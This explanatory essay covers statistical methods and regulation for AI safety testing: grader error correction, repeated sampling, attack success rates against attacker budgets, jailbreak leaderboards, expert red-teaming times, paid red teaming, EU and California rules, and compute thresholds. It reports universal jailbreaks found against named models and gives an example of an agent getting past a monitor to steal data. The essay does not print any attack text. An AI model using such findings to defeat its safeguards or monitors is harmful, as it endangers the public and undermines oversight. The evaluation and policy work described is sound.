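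Another approach splits a rare disaster into stages and tests each one separately. Suppose an AI agent can steal data only if it first finds a password, then uses it, and then gets past a monitor. If the agent fails in all 300 trials at each stage, and this shows that it gets through each less than 1% of the time, the probability of the whole chain is below one in a million. That takes 900 trials, where testing the whole chain directly would take three million. But testers have to start the later trials from situations they set up themselves, such as an agent that already has the password. If real agents reach those stages in a different state, or find a route that skips a stage, the calculation fails.

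### Errors that a longer test does not remove

All the figures so far rest on the assumption that the grader is always right. The AI judge in the crime test above was wrong 27 times in 500, and its mistakes happened to nearly cancel out, which usually won't happen.

If the grader accepts 98% of acceptable answers but catches only 70% of bad ones, the 89% service's measured score will average 0.89 × 98% + 0.11 × 30%, or 90.5%. The service's chance of passing a 1,000-question test rises from 17% to about 73%. With 10,000 questions it rises to 96%, because the measured score is then likely to be closer to the inflated average of 90.5%.

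If the regulator knows the grader's error rates, it can correct the score with a formula from 1978, which *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies to AI judges:

true rate = (measured rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Sensitivity is the share of acceptable answers that the grader accepts, and specificity is the share of bad answers that it rejects. Here the formula gives (0.905 + 0.70 − 1) / (0.98 + 0.70 − 1), which brings the score back to 89%.

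The correction depends on accurate error rates, which experts estimate by checking a sample of the grader's verdicts. If the grader accepts 97% of acceptable answers rather than 98%, the same measured score corresponds to a true rate of 90.3%, and the service should pass instead of fail. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that corrected scores become unstable when the expert-checked sample is small, and that no correction fully makes up for a poor grader. As the grader's verdicts get closer to chance, the denominator in the correction formula approaches zero, so small errors in the estimated rates cause large errors in the corrected score. For a result near the pass mark, it is probably better to have experts grade all the answers than to refine the correction.

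Models also vary from one run to the next. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) ran each prompt 20 times on Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, with different random settings, and labelled the prompt by the majority of the answers. A single run disagreed with the majority on about 7.5% of prompts. Three runs cut this to 5%. But a majority is an odd standard for safety, since a prompt that draws out harmful instructions in 8 of 20 runs would count as safe.

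Repeated runs matter most for finding dangerous prompts. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) found that estimated failure rates were near zero after a few runs per prompt, then rose and levelled off with more runs. The paper concludes that shallow testing systematically underestimates risk. That is slightly too strong, because running many prompts once each gives an unbiased estimate of the average failure rate. But a prompt that produces harmful output 2% of the time has an 82% chance of producing none in ten runs, and a criminal who finds it can keep trying.

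Finally, 1,000 related questions may provide much less information than 1,000 independent ones. Evaluators often write one request and generate variants of it, and a model that fails on one variant tends to fail on the others. If a test has 100 groups of ten variants, and results within a group have a correlation of 0.3, the test is about as informative as 1,000 / (1 + 9 × 0.3), or 270, independent questions. The 89% service then passes about 30% of the time. The effect on the rule of three can be worse. In the extreme case where all variants of a request succeed or fail together, 3,000 trials without a failure, built from 100 requests, show only that the failure rate is below 3%.

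### Where the number comes from

A regulator can use statistics to work out how reliably a test enforces a 90% pass mark, but not to justify setting the mark at 90%. Officials can choose a fixed rate, set the mark by comparison with products already in use, or calculate it from the amount of harm society will tolerate.

A fixed rate, as in China, is easy to apply, and developers know in advance what they have to achieve. But it is only loosely related to harm, because the failure rate depends on how hard the test questions are. A service might fail 10% of a set of trick questions even though its ordinary users almost never see a bad answer, and a service that is dangerous when a user persists might fail only 2% of an easy set. A fixed rate is most defensible for frequent, moderate harms, where officials can watch complaints and adjust the mark.

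Comparing a new model with a reference model avoids having to say how much harm is acceptable in absolute terms. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) makes limited use of this approach. Companies can voluntarily follow the code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter reduces some duties, such as giving outside evaluators free access, for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. Under the appendices, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the new model must score no higher than the reference on benchmarks of general and dangerous capabilities, apart from a negligible margin or minor increases that don't materially raise the risk. The company must also foresee no materially different way for the new model to cause harm.

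If each model only had to be nearly as safe as the one before, standards could slip a little with every generation. The Code limits this by requiring a reference model either to have gone through a full risk assessment of its own or to have been on the market before the Code appeared. The second option is lenient, because an old model may qualify just because nobody has found reasonable grounds to think it unacceptable.

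A comparison also needs a larger sample than most people expect. Suppose one model gives acceptable answers 90% of the time and its successor 85%. With 100 questions each, a conventional significance test will miss the difference about eight times in ten, and a careless regulator would read "no significant difference" as "equally safe". The developer should instead have to show that the new model is not worse by more than a stated amount. If that amount is two percentage points, an equally good successor needs about 2,800 questions per model to have an 80% chance of passing. Fewer are needed if both models answer the same questions and tend to fail on the same ones. The Code lists large enough samples and statistical power among the ways to show that an evaluation is sound.

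### Working back from tolerable harm

Nuclear and aviation regulators often start with a risk tolerance, which is the greatest risk someone will accept, stated as the severity of a harm and its probability. In principle, a pass mark can be calculated from it. Suppose a government will accept a 1 in 1,000 chance per year that a chatbot enables a mass poisoning. Suppose also that 200 people a year seriously try to get such help, and that 1% of those who get it succeed. If the model helps with a share f of these requests, the yearly risk is about 200 × f × 0.01, or 2f. So f must be no more than 1 in 2,000, and by the rule of three, showing this takes 6,000 trials in which the model never helps.

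All these inputs are invented, and real ones would be little better than guesses. If 2,000 people try each year instead of 200, the test needs 60,000 trials. But the method lets critics see and dispute each guess, which they can't do when a pass mark of 90% is given without its reasoning.

AI developers have mostly not taken even the first step. Twelve companies published frameworks for managing catastrophic risks after a 2024 summit in Seoul. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored these frameworks against practices from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. Meta scored highest on defining a risk tolerance, with 22%, followed by OpenAI with 16% and xAI with 13%. None of the companies combined severity with probability, and none set a measurable pass mark for its safeguards, such as a jailbreak success rate below 1%. The scores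 involve judgement and cover only written commitments, so a company may be more careful in practice than its framework requires. But the written commitments are what matter to a regulator that wants to hold companies to their own frameworks.

Some frameworks also had "marginal risk" clauses, which let a company judge its safeguards against what competitors do. Anthropic wrote in its May 2025 framework, since replaced, that it might lower its required safeguards if another developer released equally dangerous capabilities without them. This reasoning is sound for one company, because its caution would prevent little harm once the capabilities were available elsewhere, but if every company reasons this way, the least careful one sets the standard for all of them.

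Where companies do give numbers, they usually describe only severity. Stelling and colleagues quote xAI's figure of more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism, and OpenAI's definition of severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Anthropic took a similar approach in a draft bill for the US Congress, which Politico obtained in October 2026. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) reports that the bill would let the government block a model only if the model could cause at least $1 billion in damage or kill or seriously injure about 50 people. The harm would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escapes its developer's control. Independent evaluators would report such a danger to the Commerce Department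 within 72 hours, and the department would have to persuade a federal judge.

The bill's failure to specify a probability is a bigger problem than its cut-off of 50 casualties, which TechSpot mocks for apparently permitting 49 deaths. Any cut-off excludes cases just below it, and other laws would still cover smaller harms. But almost any capable model "could" contribute to 50 casualties if a one-in-a-billion chance counts, so the judge would have to decide case by case, with no figure to go on, what probability is high enough. A bill that said "a chance above 1 in 1,000 per year" would set a standard that is harder to prove in court, but everyone would be arguing about the same probability.

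### Who should choose

*Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) reports the views of 166 experts on setting thresholds, collected in autumn 2024. They rated statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). They firmly rejected thresholds set by AI companies alone (−1.43) and mildly rejected thresholds set by governments alone (−0.42). They preferred panels that also include academics, civil society and the people affected (1.08). They worried about conflicts of interest (1.54), companies playing down risks (1.44) and Goodhart's law (1.20).

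The experts did not favour any one way of justifying a tolerated level of risk. They gave similar support to expert opinion (0.63), thresholds from other industries (0.61) and weighing costs against benefits (0.59), and were neutral about copying the levels of risk that people accept in daily life, such as driving (−0.02). The thresholds they wanted can't be reduced to a single pass mark. They wanted different thresholds for different harms (1.22), with one level above which a risk is unacceptable (1.25) and a lower one below which no further safeguards are necessary (0.91). Between the two, companies would keep adding safeguards until the cost became grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

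The experts wanted thresholds to be enforceable (1.46), but they averaged 0.00 on a strict rule that a system over a risk threshold may not go into use. Schuett and colleagues attribute this mainly to unreliable methods of estimating risk. That unreliability makes it reasonable to hesitate over a figure like the poisoning estimate above, which one guess can change tenfold. It is a weaker reason to oppose a strict pass mark for something an evaluator can count, such as failures in 6,000 trials.

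The EU Code lets companies choose the level but limits how they choose it. For each major risk, such as chemical and biological weapons or loss of control, a company defines tiers by what a model can do. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must lie beyond what the model has reached. The company must explain why staying within them keeps the risk acceptable, and it must add a safety margin. Beyond sampling error, the margin must allow for later improvements in the model, tests that failed to bring out its full abilities, and people getting round the safeguards. If the risk is not acceptable, the company must not proceed.

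These criteria contain no numbers, and the accompanying risk estimates can be as loose as "moderate" or "unlikely". CSET sees setting the tiers in advance as the main protection, because a company then can't quietly relax them when a release is due. It can still revise them openly, as long as it records how and why and gives the EU's AI Office the new version within five business days of confirming it.

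## Measuring robustness to misuse and changed conditions

The safety margin in the EU Code has to allow for people getting round a model's safeguards, so a company needs to know how hard that is to choose a sensible margin. Engineers call a model's resistance to such attempts "robustness". They also use the word for two other qualities: behaving the same way when a user rewords a request, and performing well on inputs unlike those used in training and testing. A model can be good at one of these and bad at the others, so a law that demands only "robustness" leaves unclear which it requires.

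### A measure for each kind

To measure stability under rewording, an evaluator can write five versions of each of 200 requests and count the requests on which the model behaves correctly all five times. This count can't be worked out from the average over all 1,000 prompts. If the model gets 50 prompts wrong, its average is 95%, but the failures could all be on ten requests, which leaves 95% of the requests stable, or on 50 different ones, which leaves only 75%. Wording can also matter when nobody is attempting misuse. *Updates on AISI's work*, the blog of the AI Security Institute, a British government research body, reports an April 2026 finding that phrasing affects how readily models tell users what they want to hear.

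The natural measure of robustness to unfamiliar inputs is the drop in score from ordinary to unusual conditions. If a model refuses 96% of dangerous requests in English and 81% in Swahili, the drop is 15 percentage points. The evaluator should publish the lower score along with the drop, since a model that does equally badly in every language shows no drop. Deciding what counts as unfamiliar is harder, because developers train general-purpose models on much of the internet and often don't say exactly what they used. A regulator can at least name the conditions it cares about, such as particular languages or very long conversations.

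Measuring resistance to attack requires a different approach, because an attacker looks for the model's worst answer rather than its average one. Evaluators use red teaming, in which people or programs try to make a system misbehave.

### Attack success rates and the attacker's budget

Red teaming usually produces an attack success rate, the share of attempts that draw out forbidden behaviour. But Chouldechova and colleagues point out that published rates often give the share of harmful requests that the attacker eventually got answered, however many attempts each one took. Such a rate depends heavily on the number of attempts, because if each independent attempt succeeds with probability p, at least one of n attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n.

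| Chance of success per attempt | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% on every request | 1% | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% on every request | 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 1% on average, but very uneven between requests | 1% | 7% | 22% | 37% |

A developer could truthfully report either a 1% or a 63% attack success rate for the model in the top row. The rate therefore can't be interpreted without knowing the attacker's budget, which includes the number of attempts as well as time, money, skill and access.

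Differences in the number of attempts can also mislead researchers. Chouldechova and colleagues describe a study that reported 89% success for its own attack and 31% for a rival, but gave its own attack 392 answers per request to choose from and the rival only one. They also found that repeating plain requests 50 times to Llama 2 7B, an older Meta model, succeeded on 83% of the requests. The best of 17 specialised attacks in an earlier study had reached 88%, though with a different grader.

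Developers' own figures need the same care. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in its set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The increase suggests progress, but the refusal rate doesn't show how often repeated attempts would succeed. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, the chance that at least one of ten would succeed is 59%. If instead a fixed group of requests always got through and the rest never did, making a request ten times would achieve no more than making it once.

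Real models fall between these extremes. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) assumes that each request has its own chance of success per attempt, drawn from a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for values between 0 and 1. The share of requests that have not succeeded after N attempts then shrinks roughly in proportion to N^(−α), where a small α means that many requests have almost no chance of success. With α = 0.1, as in the bottom row of the table, each tenfold increase in attempts multiplies this share by about 0.8, so 78% of requests have not succeeded after 100 attempts and 63% have not after 1,000.

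This formula could save a regulator a lot of money by reducing the number of attempts a test needs. Feng and colleagues used 100 attempts per request to forecast the success rate at 1,000, with an average error of less than two percentage points, compared with 12 for a simpler method. They also found that one attack on GPT-4.1-mini was less successful than another on the first attempt but had overtaken it by the fifteenth, so a test that allows only one attempt can misidentify the greater threat.

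The forecast still assumes that repeated attempts at the same request are independent, but real attackers learn from their failures, which makes later attempts more likely to succeed. A company can make attacks harder by closing suspicious accounts. If it closes an account after five flagged attempts, an attacker who needs 100 attempts also needs 20 accounts. Neither effect shows up in a test that sends every prompt through one unrestricted account.

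Grading errors can also make equally robust models look different. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which attacks on two models actually succeed half the time and the grader judges 80% of each model's answers correctly. The measured success rates are 46% and 60%, because the grader tends to miss successful attacks on the first model and to count failed attacks on the second as successes. A regulator comparing companies should therefore check the grader's accuracy separately on each company's model.

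### Guarantees for image classifiers

For image classifiers, which assign each picture one label from a fixed list, researchers found a way to measure robustness that does not depend on the attacker's budget. During the 2010s, researchers showed that changes too small for people to notice could make a classifier mislabel a picture, and attackers kept breaking the proposed defences. Some researchers turned to proving that no picture within a set distance of the original could receive a different label.

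In randomised smoothing, a method from around 2019, the classifier labels thousands of copies of a picture, after random noise is added to every colour value in each copy, and returns the most common label. A small change to the original picture shifts the distribution of noisy copies only slightly, so most of the labels stay the same. If the most common label has probability p, which must be above one half, and the noise has standard deviation σ, no change shorter than σ × Φ⁻¹(p) can alter the result. Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share p of the area to its left, and the length of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the colour values.

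With colour values from 0 to 1, σ = 0.5 and p = 99%, the guaranteed distance is 0.5 × 2.33, or about 1.16. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 colour values. An attacker could switch one of them from 0 to 1, or shift all of them by just under 0.003, and the label would stay the same. The corresponding metric, certified accuracy, is the share of test pictures that the classifier labels correctly with a guarantee at the chosen distance. Apart from a small statistical uncertainty in estimating p, the guarantee holds whatever resources the attacker has. But it covers only changes within that distance, and even a slight rotation of the picture can exceed the limit.

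Language has no comparable measure of distance. "The patient is now allergic to penicillin" differs by one letter from "The patient is not allergic to penicillin", but a model should respond to them differently. A French translation changes nearly every letter but keeps the meaning. A guarantee based on the number of changed letters would cover prompts that need different answers and leave out rewordings that need the same one. Researchers can prove results for narrow sets of edits, such as swaps from a fixed list of synonyms, but an attacker can make edits that aren't on the list. A chatbot also answers in free text, so there is no single label that a proof could show stays the same.

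For language models, a public body has to rely on tests that show how much effort a successful attack took, or how much effort testers spent without succeeding.

### Fixed sets of attacks

The cheapest approach is to run the same attacks on every model. MLCommons, an industry consortium that runs AI benchmarks, does this with AILuminate, a general test of the safety of AI products (Ghosh, Frase and colleagues, 2025, *AILuminate*). According to MLCommons' *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security*, the AILuminate family covers 12 categories of hazard with 59,624 prompts, and evaluators have run it on 109 models. AILuminate grades a system by comparing it with a reference system. In MLCommons' *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5*, no system earned "Excellent" for safety and three earned "Very Good", which means somewhat better than the reference.

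The jailbreak benchmark grades a system on ordinary harmful prompts, then again under widely known attacks, using the same grading rules. MLCommons calls the difference between the two scores the Resilience Gap. It tested 39 models, and all scored worse under attack.

A regulator should set the pass mark on a model's score under attack. The gap between that score and the model's normal score helps a developer find weaknesses, but a smaller gap doesn't always mean a safer model. A model that falls from 95% safe answers to 80% has a gap of 15 points, while one that falls from 60% to 55% has a gap of only five but is far less safe under attack. The regulator should also keep using the old reference system, because replacing it with a better one would lower every model's grade even if the models hadn't changed. The first jailbreak results don't name the systems tested, so buyers can't use them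 to choose one.

*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), a newer project from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, expresses the result in dollars. The team tested leading models on requests in five threat areas (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber). They looked for universal jailbreaks, defined as attacks that work on more than 75% of the requests in at least one area. They tried 1,000 random combinations of known techniques, then 500 combinations chosen by an experienced red teamer.

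| Model | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks in 500 expert-chosen attacks | Estimated cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |

The expert's choices raised the success rate from 6% to 77% for Grok and from 2% to 46% for Gemini, but both searches found largely the same weaknesses in each model. Random search therefore seems good enough for ranking models, though it greatly underestimates what a skilled person could do. The 75% requirement also protects the result from grading errors. The AI graders wrongly flagged 2.3% of failed attacks as successes. If one flagged answer in 100 attempts counted as a break, and the errors were independent, a perfectly safe model would be marked as failing on 90%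 of requests.

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) suggests that governments could require this standard when they buy AI systems. This is a reasonable use because failing is informative. Timm and colleagues say that other developers already run defences that would have stopped these attacks. Passing is much less informative because the tests leave out attacks that adjust to the model's responses, and defences that do well against fixed attacks often fail against attackers who adapt. Timm and colleagues also note that fixed attacks tend to stop making progress against the best-defended models.

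Fixed test sets also age quickly, because developers patch widely circulated attacks and a model may recognise a familiar test. Results can also depend heavily on the designers' choice of test conditions. Cisco (2026) found that success rates for single-message attacks and longer conversations differed by as much as 55 percentage points for one model, and that neither kind of attack was always more successful.

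### Hours of expert effort

The AI Security Institute gives experts a model and measures how long they take to defeat its safeguards. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two leading systems released six months apart in 2024 and 2025. Experts took 10 minutes to defeat the safeguards against biological misuse in one and more than seven hours in the other. They eventually found a universal jailbreak for every system they tested. Times also varied within a single model. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk by the leader of the institute's red team, Davies (2025) gives five hours for biological requests and 10 minutes for other harmful content.

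More recent tests covered cyberattacks. In spring 2026, the institute took six hours to develop a jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied, The Decoder reported. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but a configuration problem kept the institute from checking the final version. For GPT-5.6, the institute found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before launch, some within hours, according to the security vendor Penligent's account of OpenAI's documentation. OpenAI addressed those attacks before release, so FAR.AI tested a better-defended system. Still, the institute expected more red teaming to find similar attacks, so FAR.AI's zeros don't prove that the system is safe.

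Experts always find a jailbreak eventually, so the existence of one is a poor trigger for government action. In June 2026, the US government barred foreigners from using Claude Fable 5, reportedly after Amazon found a jailbreak, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76*. Anthropic suspended the model for everyone and brought it back on 30 June with a new system for blocking jailbreaks. Under a rule based on effort, the government's decision would have depended on how long Amazon took to find the jailbreak and whether it worked on other requests.

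The time to a breakthrough is a noisy measure, though. Suppose a breakthrough is equally likely at every moment, with an average wait of seven hours. A single attempt would then have a 13% chance of taking less than one hour and a 14% chance of taking more than 14 hours. If two equally strong systems were each attacked once, their times would differ by a factor of two or more in two-thirds of comparisons, and by a factor of 40 or more in about 5%. Several teams working separately would give a much better estimate, but few people have the skills. Attackers also get faster with practice, so a falling time may reflect better attackers rather than weaker safeguards.

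The unit's one great advantage is that a regulator can connect it to harm. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) simulates when in the year people start trying to defeat the safeguards, how long each keeps going, and how much damage follows if one succeeds. As a simplified example with invented numbers, suppose 200 people try each year, and 180 give up after an hour while 20 persist for ten hours. Safeguards that take ten minutes to defeat stop nobody, while those that take seven hours stop all but 20. But if somebody publishes a working jailbreak for the seven-hour safeguards halfway through the year and the company doesn't fix it, 110 people succeed, ten in the first half and 100 in the second. How fast a company repairs its safeguards can therefore matter as much as how strong they were at launch.

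The institute also depends on companies for access to their models. In September 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) relayed reports that both companies would keep new models from it. But that December, the institute published results for two of OpenAI's newest models in *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (AI Security Institute, 2026). The cyber safeguards were switched off for these tests, so the results show what the models can do but not how well the safeguards hold.

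### Paying challengers

A third design opens the search to outsiders and pays them for what they find. *Using Market Design to Improve Red Teaming of Generative AI Models*, an April 2024 policy brief by Rehse, Valet and Walter from the German economic research institute ZEW, proposes separating four roles. Red teamers look for inputs that produce unwanted behaviour. Validators check each finding and judge how severe it is. An independent organiser recruits both groups and provides the infrastructure. The developer supplies the model and pays for the exercise.

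The separation fixes a weakness in companies' internal testing, where red teamers often judge their own success. The brief also proposes paying red teamers according to how harmful and how novel their findings are. Suppose a severe new flaw pays €10,000, a close copy of it €1,000 and a minor new flaw €2,000. Once somebody has reported the severe flaw, the others earn more by looking for new flaws than by submitting copies, so they spread out across the enormous range of possible inputs. Developers also have a reason to test thoroughly beforehand, since every flaw they miss costs them money.

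Rehse and colleagues compare this to company audits, which the audited company also pays for. As with audits, there is a risk that an organiser will be lenient to win repeat business, because in their design the developer commissions the organiser. It would be better for the regulator to assign organisers and collect the fee.

Rehse and colleagues want red-teaming exercises to estimate how likely unwanted behaviour is for a given level of effort, measured for instance by spending or skill. A regulator could offer €50,000 for a severe flaw and record how long the offer goes unclaimed. It would also need to know how many skilled people tried. The number of vulnerabilities found does not measure robustness. An exercise on AI agents by the AI Security Institute and the company Gray Swan identified 62,000, but the same total could come from a few weak systems or from a huge number of attempts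 on strong ones.

| Design | Cost | Repeatability | How soon it goes out of date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed attacks | Low per model once the set exists | High | Within months, as developers patch known attacks |
| Expert effort | High, with few qualified people | Low unless several teams take part | The method lasts, but a result can lapse with the next update or published jailbreak |
| Paid challengers | High, and hard to predict | Low, because the participants and their knowledge change | Slowly, if the search continues after release |

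Given these costs, it makes sense to run fixed attacks on every model, exclude the models that fail, and reserve expert testing for models with dangerous abilities. Paid challengers are most useful after release, when new attacks appear and the developer keeps changing the product. A capability score cannot replace any of these three methods. In data from one of the institute's public competitions, capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in how well models resisted attacks.

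### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to maintain an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life, but it sets no numerical threshold. Providers must state the accuracy and the metrics behind it in the instructions for use. The systems must be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, and must resist outsiders who try to change their behaviour or exploit their weaknesses. These requirements cover both changed conditions and deliberate attack, but the article doesn't specify what resources testers should assume an attacker has. Providers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks have a separate duty to carry out adversarial testing.

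Technical standards are supposed to supply the details. The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes a harmonised standard as one that has been reviewed and listed in the EU's Official Journal. A provider that follows such a standard is legally presumed to comply with the requirements it covers. According to the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's scientific service, the duties for high-risk systems were to start in August 2026 under the law's original timetable, but the standards ran late. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC (2025), the European bodies that write the standards, decided to skip the final vote on a draft if the earlier consultation went well.

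Comments on prEN 18229-2, the draft standard for accuracy and robustness, closed on 6 January 2026, according to the Institute for Standardization of Serbia's *prSRPS EN 18229-2:2025* (2025). The cybersecurity draft, CEN and CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), went out for consultation only in May. According to Digital Policy Alert, a quality management standard gained harmonised status on 14 October 2026, but it covers how a provider organises its work. A provider that follows it still has to decide how many attacks its system should withstand and persuade whoever checks the system that this number is enough.

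## Deciding which models a rule covers

Expert red teaming costs too much to require for every model, so a law needs a cheap way to choose which models must undergo it. Legislators have mostly used training compute, measured in arithmetic operations. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025, sets the threshold at 10^26.

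### How to count the operations

A developer can estimate training compute from the model's design. Training takes about six operations per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) for each token of training text. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10^11 × 1.5 × 10^13, or 9 × 10^24 operations, just below the European threshold. If a model uses only some of its parameters for each token, only those count.

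A second method estimates compute from the chips used. At 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second per chip, a realistic rate for Nvidia's H100, 10,000 chips perform 10^25 operations in about 30 days. At a rental price of $2 per chip-hour, that run costs about $14 million, and a run of 10^26 operations costs about $140 million.

The measure appeals to legislators because a developer can do these calculations before training starts and an inspector can check them against invoices and electricity bills. Hiding a run of 10^26 operations would mean hiding 100,000 such chips for a month. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) makes this case and adds that larger training runs have tended to produce more capable models, which can do more damage. According to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, SB 53 requires the department to review the law's definitions every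 year, starting by 1 January 2027. The department must consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will apply to them, how simple the rule is, and whether outsiders can verify whether it applies.

The count still depends on which computing the law includes. SB 53 counts the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes by the developer. The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 also count computing that a developer uses to generate artificial training data. Suppose a company trains a large model with 5 × 10^26 operations, then uses its answers to train a small one with 5 × 10^25. The small model can gain much of the large one's ability, but it could fall below SB 53's threshold because the law's definition doesn't mention the computing used to produce the answers.

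### What the two laws do with the count

The legal test in Article 51 of the AI Act is whether a model has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has them if its training used more than 10^25 operations. The developer must then notify the Commission within two weeks, but can argue that the model is an exception.

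The Commission can also designate a model below the line, on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of independent scientists. Annex XIII of the Act lists what it should consider:

- the number of parameters
- the quality or size of the training data
- training compute, or a substitute such as the cost, time or energy of training
- the kinds of input and output, such as text, images or biological sequences
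- results on benchmarks, including how well the model adapts to new tasks, how autonomous it is and which tools it can use
- its reach in the EU market, which the Act presumes to be high once 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access
- the number of registered end users

The Annex doesn't weight its criteria, so a developer below the computing threshold can't work out from it whether the Commission will designate a model. That uncertainty is the drawback of letting the Commission catch a dangerous model that took little computing to train.

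The Commission can change the 10^25 figure itself through a delegated act, which is secondary law that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object. The Act lists better algorithms and more efficient hardware as reasons to change the figure. California's Department of Technology can recommend changes, but only the legislature can make them.

California's SB 53 sets two levels of duties. According to a California Assembly analysis, a developer that meets only the compute threshold must publish a high-level transparency report. A developer that also has more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and a report on each model it releases. The law lets companies decide what these safeguards contain. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes the law's purpose as generating evidence for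 later policy, and says the choice of which companies to cover is one of the decisions that will shape the system for years. New York and Illinois have adopted similar rules, so a poorly chosen threshold in California could cause problems elsewhere.

### Efficient models below the line

On 4 December 2026, Kaplan disclosed that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with fewer than 10^26 operations each. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that these included some models that set new performance records. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) passes on a clarification from Anthropic's Sam McCandlish that the figure includes reinforcement learning and other later training. The models therefore fell below California's threshold because they needed less computing than legislators expected of the most capable models, not because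 of a gap in how the threshold counts operations.

Anthropic is probably still subject to SB 53. In a reply to backslashN, the commenter Vladimir_Nesov points out that the company's largest models may still have exceeded 10^26 training operations. One such model is enough to make a company with Anthropic's revenue a "large frontier developer". But the duty to report on each release applies to frontier models, and most of the 2026 Claude models would not qualify.

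Algorithms keep getting more efficient, so this will happen more often. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) puts models and benchmarks on one scale, so that models that never took the same tests can be compared. It estimates that the training compute needed for a given level of capability falls about sixfold a year. At that rate, a capability that takes 10^26 operations today would take 10^25 in about 15 months (log 10 / log 6 = 1.29 years). On this estimate, California would have to lower SB 53's threshold to 10^25 by the end of 2026 to catch the capabilities that took 10^26 operations when the governor signed the law in September 2025.

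The 15-month figure assumes that efficiency improves sixfold a year. If it improves threefold, the same drop takes 25 months, and if tenfold, 12. Savings may also come more slowly in small training runs. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many innovations help much more in large runs. In an invented example, one design makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10^20 operations and four times as efficient at 10^25. A sixfold yearly gain among the largest models may therefore overstate how quickly a small developer can catch up.

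The threshold will also cover a growing number of models, because developers keep doing larger training runs. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that 103 to 306 models will have passed 10^25 operations by the end of 2028. Epoch AI, a research group, concludes that regulators will have to either cope with many covered models or keep raising the threshold.

Whether a compute threshold should rise or fall over time depends on what the rule is for. If the rule is meant to cover every model that could help someone make a pathogen, the threshold has to fall, because such models take less and less computing to train. A rule for the most advanced models, whose abilities nobody has seen before, needs a threshold that rises with the largest training runs. Kumar and Manning also considered a threshold one order of magnitude below the largest run to date, and found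 that it would cover a fairly steady 14 to 16 models a year. A regulator would need to know the size of the largest run, however, and outsiders often get this wrong. Vladimir_Nesov had guessed 3 × 10^26 operations for a group of Claude models and now thinks that several of them took less than 10^26.

### Computing at the time of use

Neither threshold counts the compute used to run a model. A user can let a model reason for longer before answering, or run it many times and keep the best result. If a model finds a particular software flaw in 2% of attempts, 100 independent attempts will find it at least once 87% of the time, with no change in the model's training compute.

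If a rule counted the computing used to run a model as well as to train it, the total would mostly measure how popular the model is. A model with 100 billion parameters performs about 2 × 10^11 operations for each token it produces. If its users generate 10 trillion tokens a day, they reach 10^25 operations in five days. It is more useful for a capability test to state how much computing the evaluator allowed per task, and to allow as much as a well-funded attacker could afford.

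### Compute as a first filter

Defenders of compute thresholds reply that training compute only needs to work as a first filter. *Training Compute Thresholds* recommends using it to find models that deserve notification and further testing, but advises against using it alone to decide which safeguards a model needs. The Institute for Law & AI agrees, calling compute an "excellent initial filter" in comments on a draft report for California and suggesting the addition of capability evaluations, exemptions and different tiers of duties. On this view, if the filter catches a harmless model, its developer only has to complete some paperwork and a short test.

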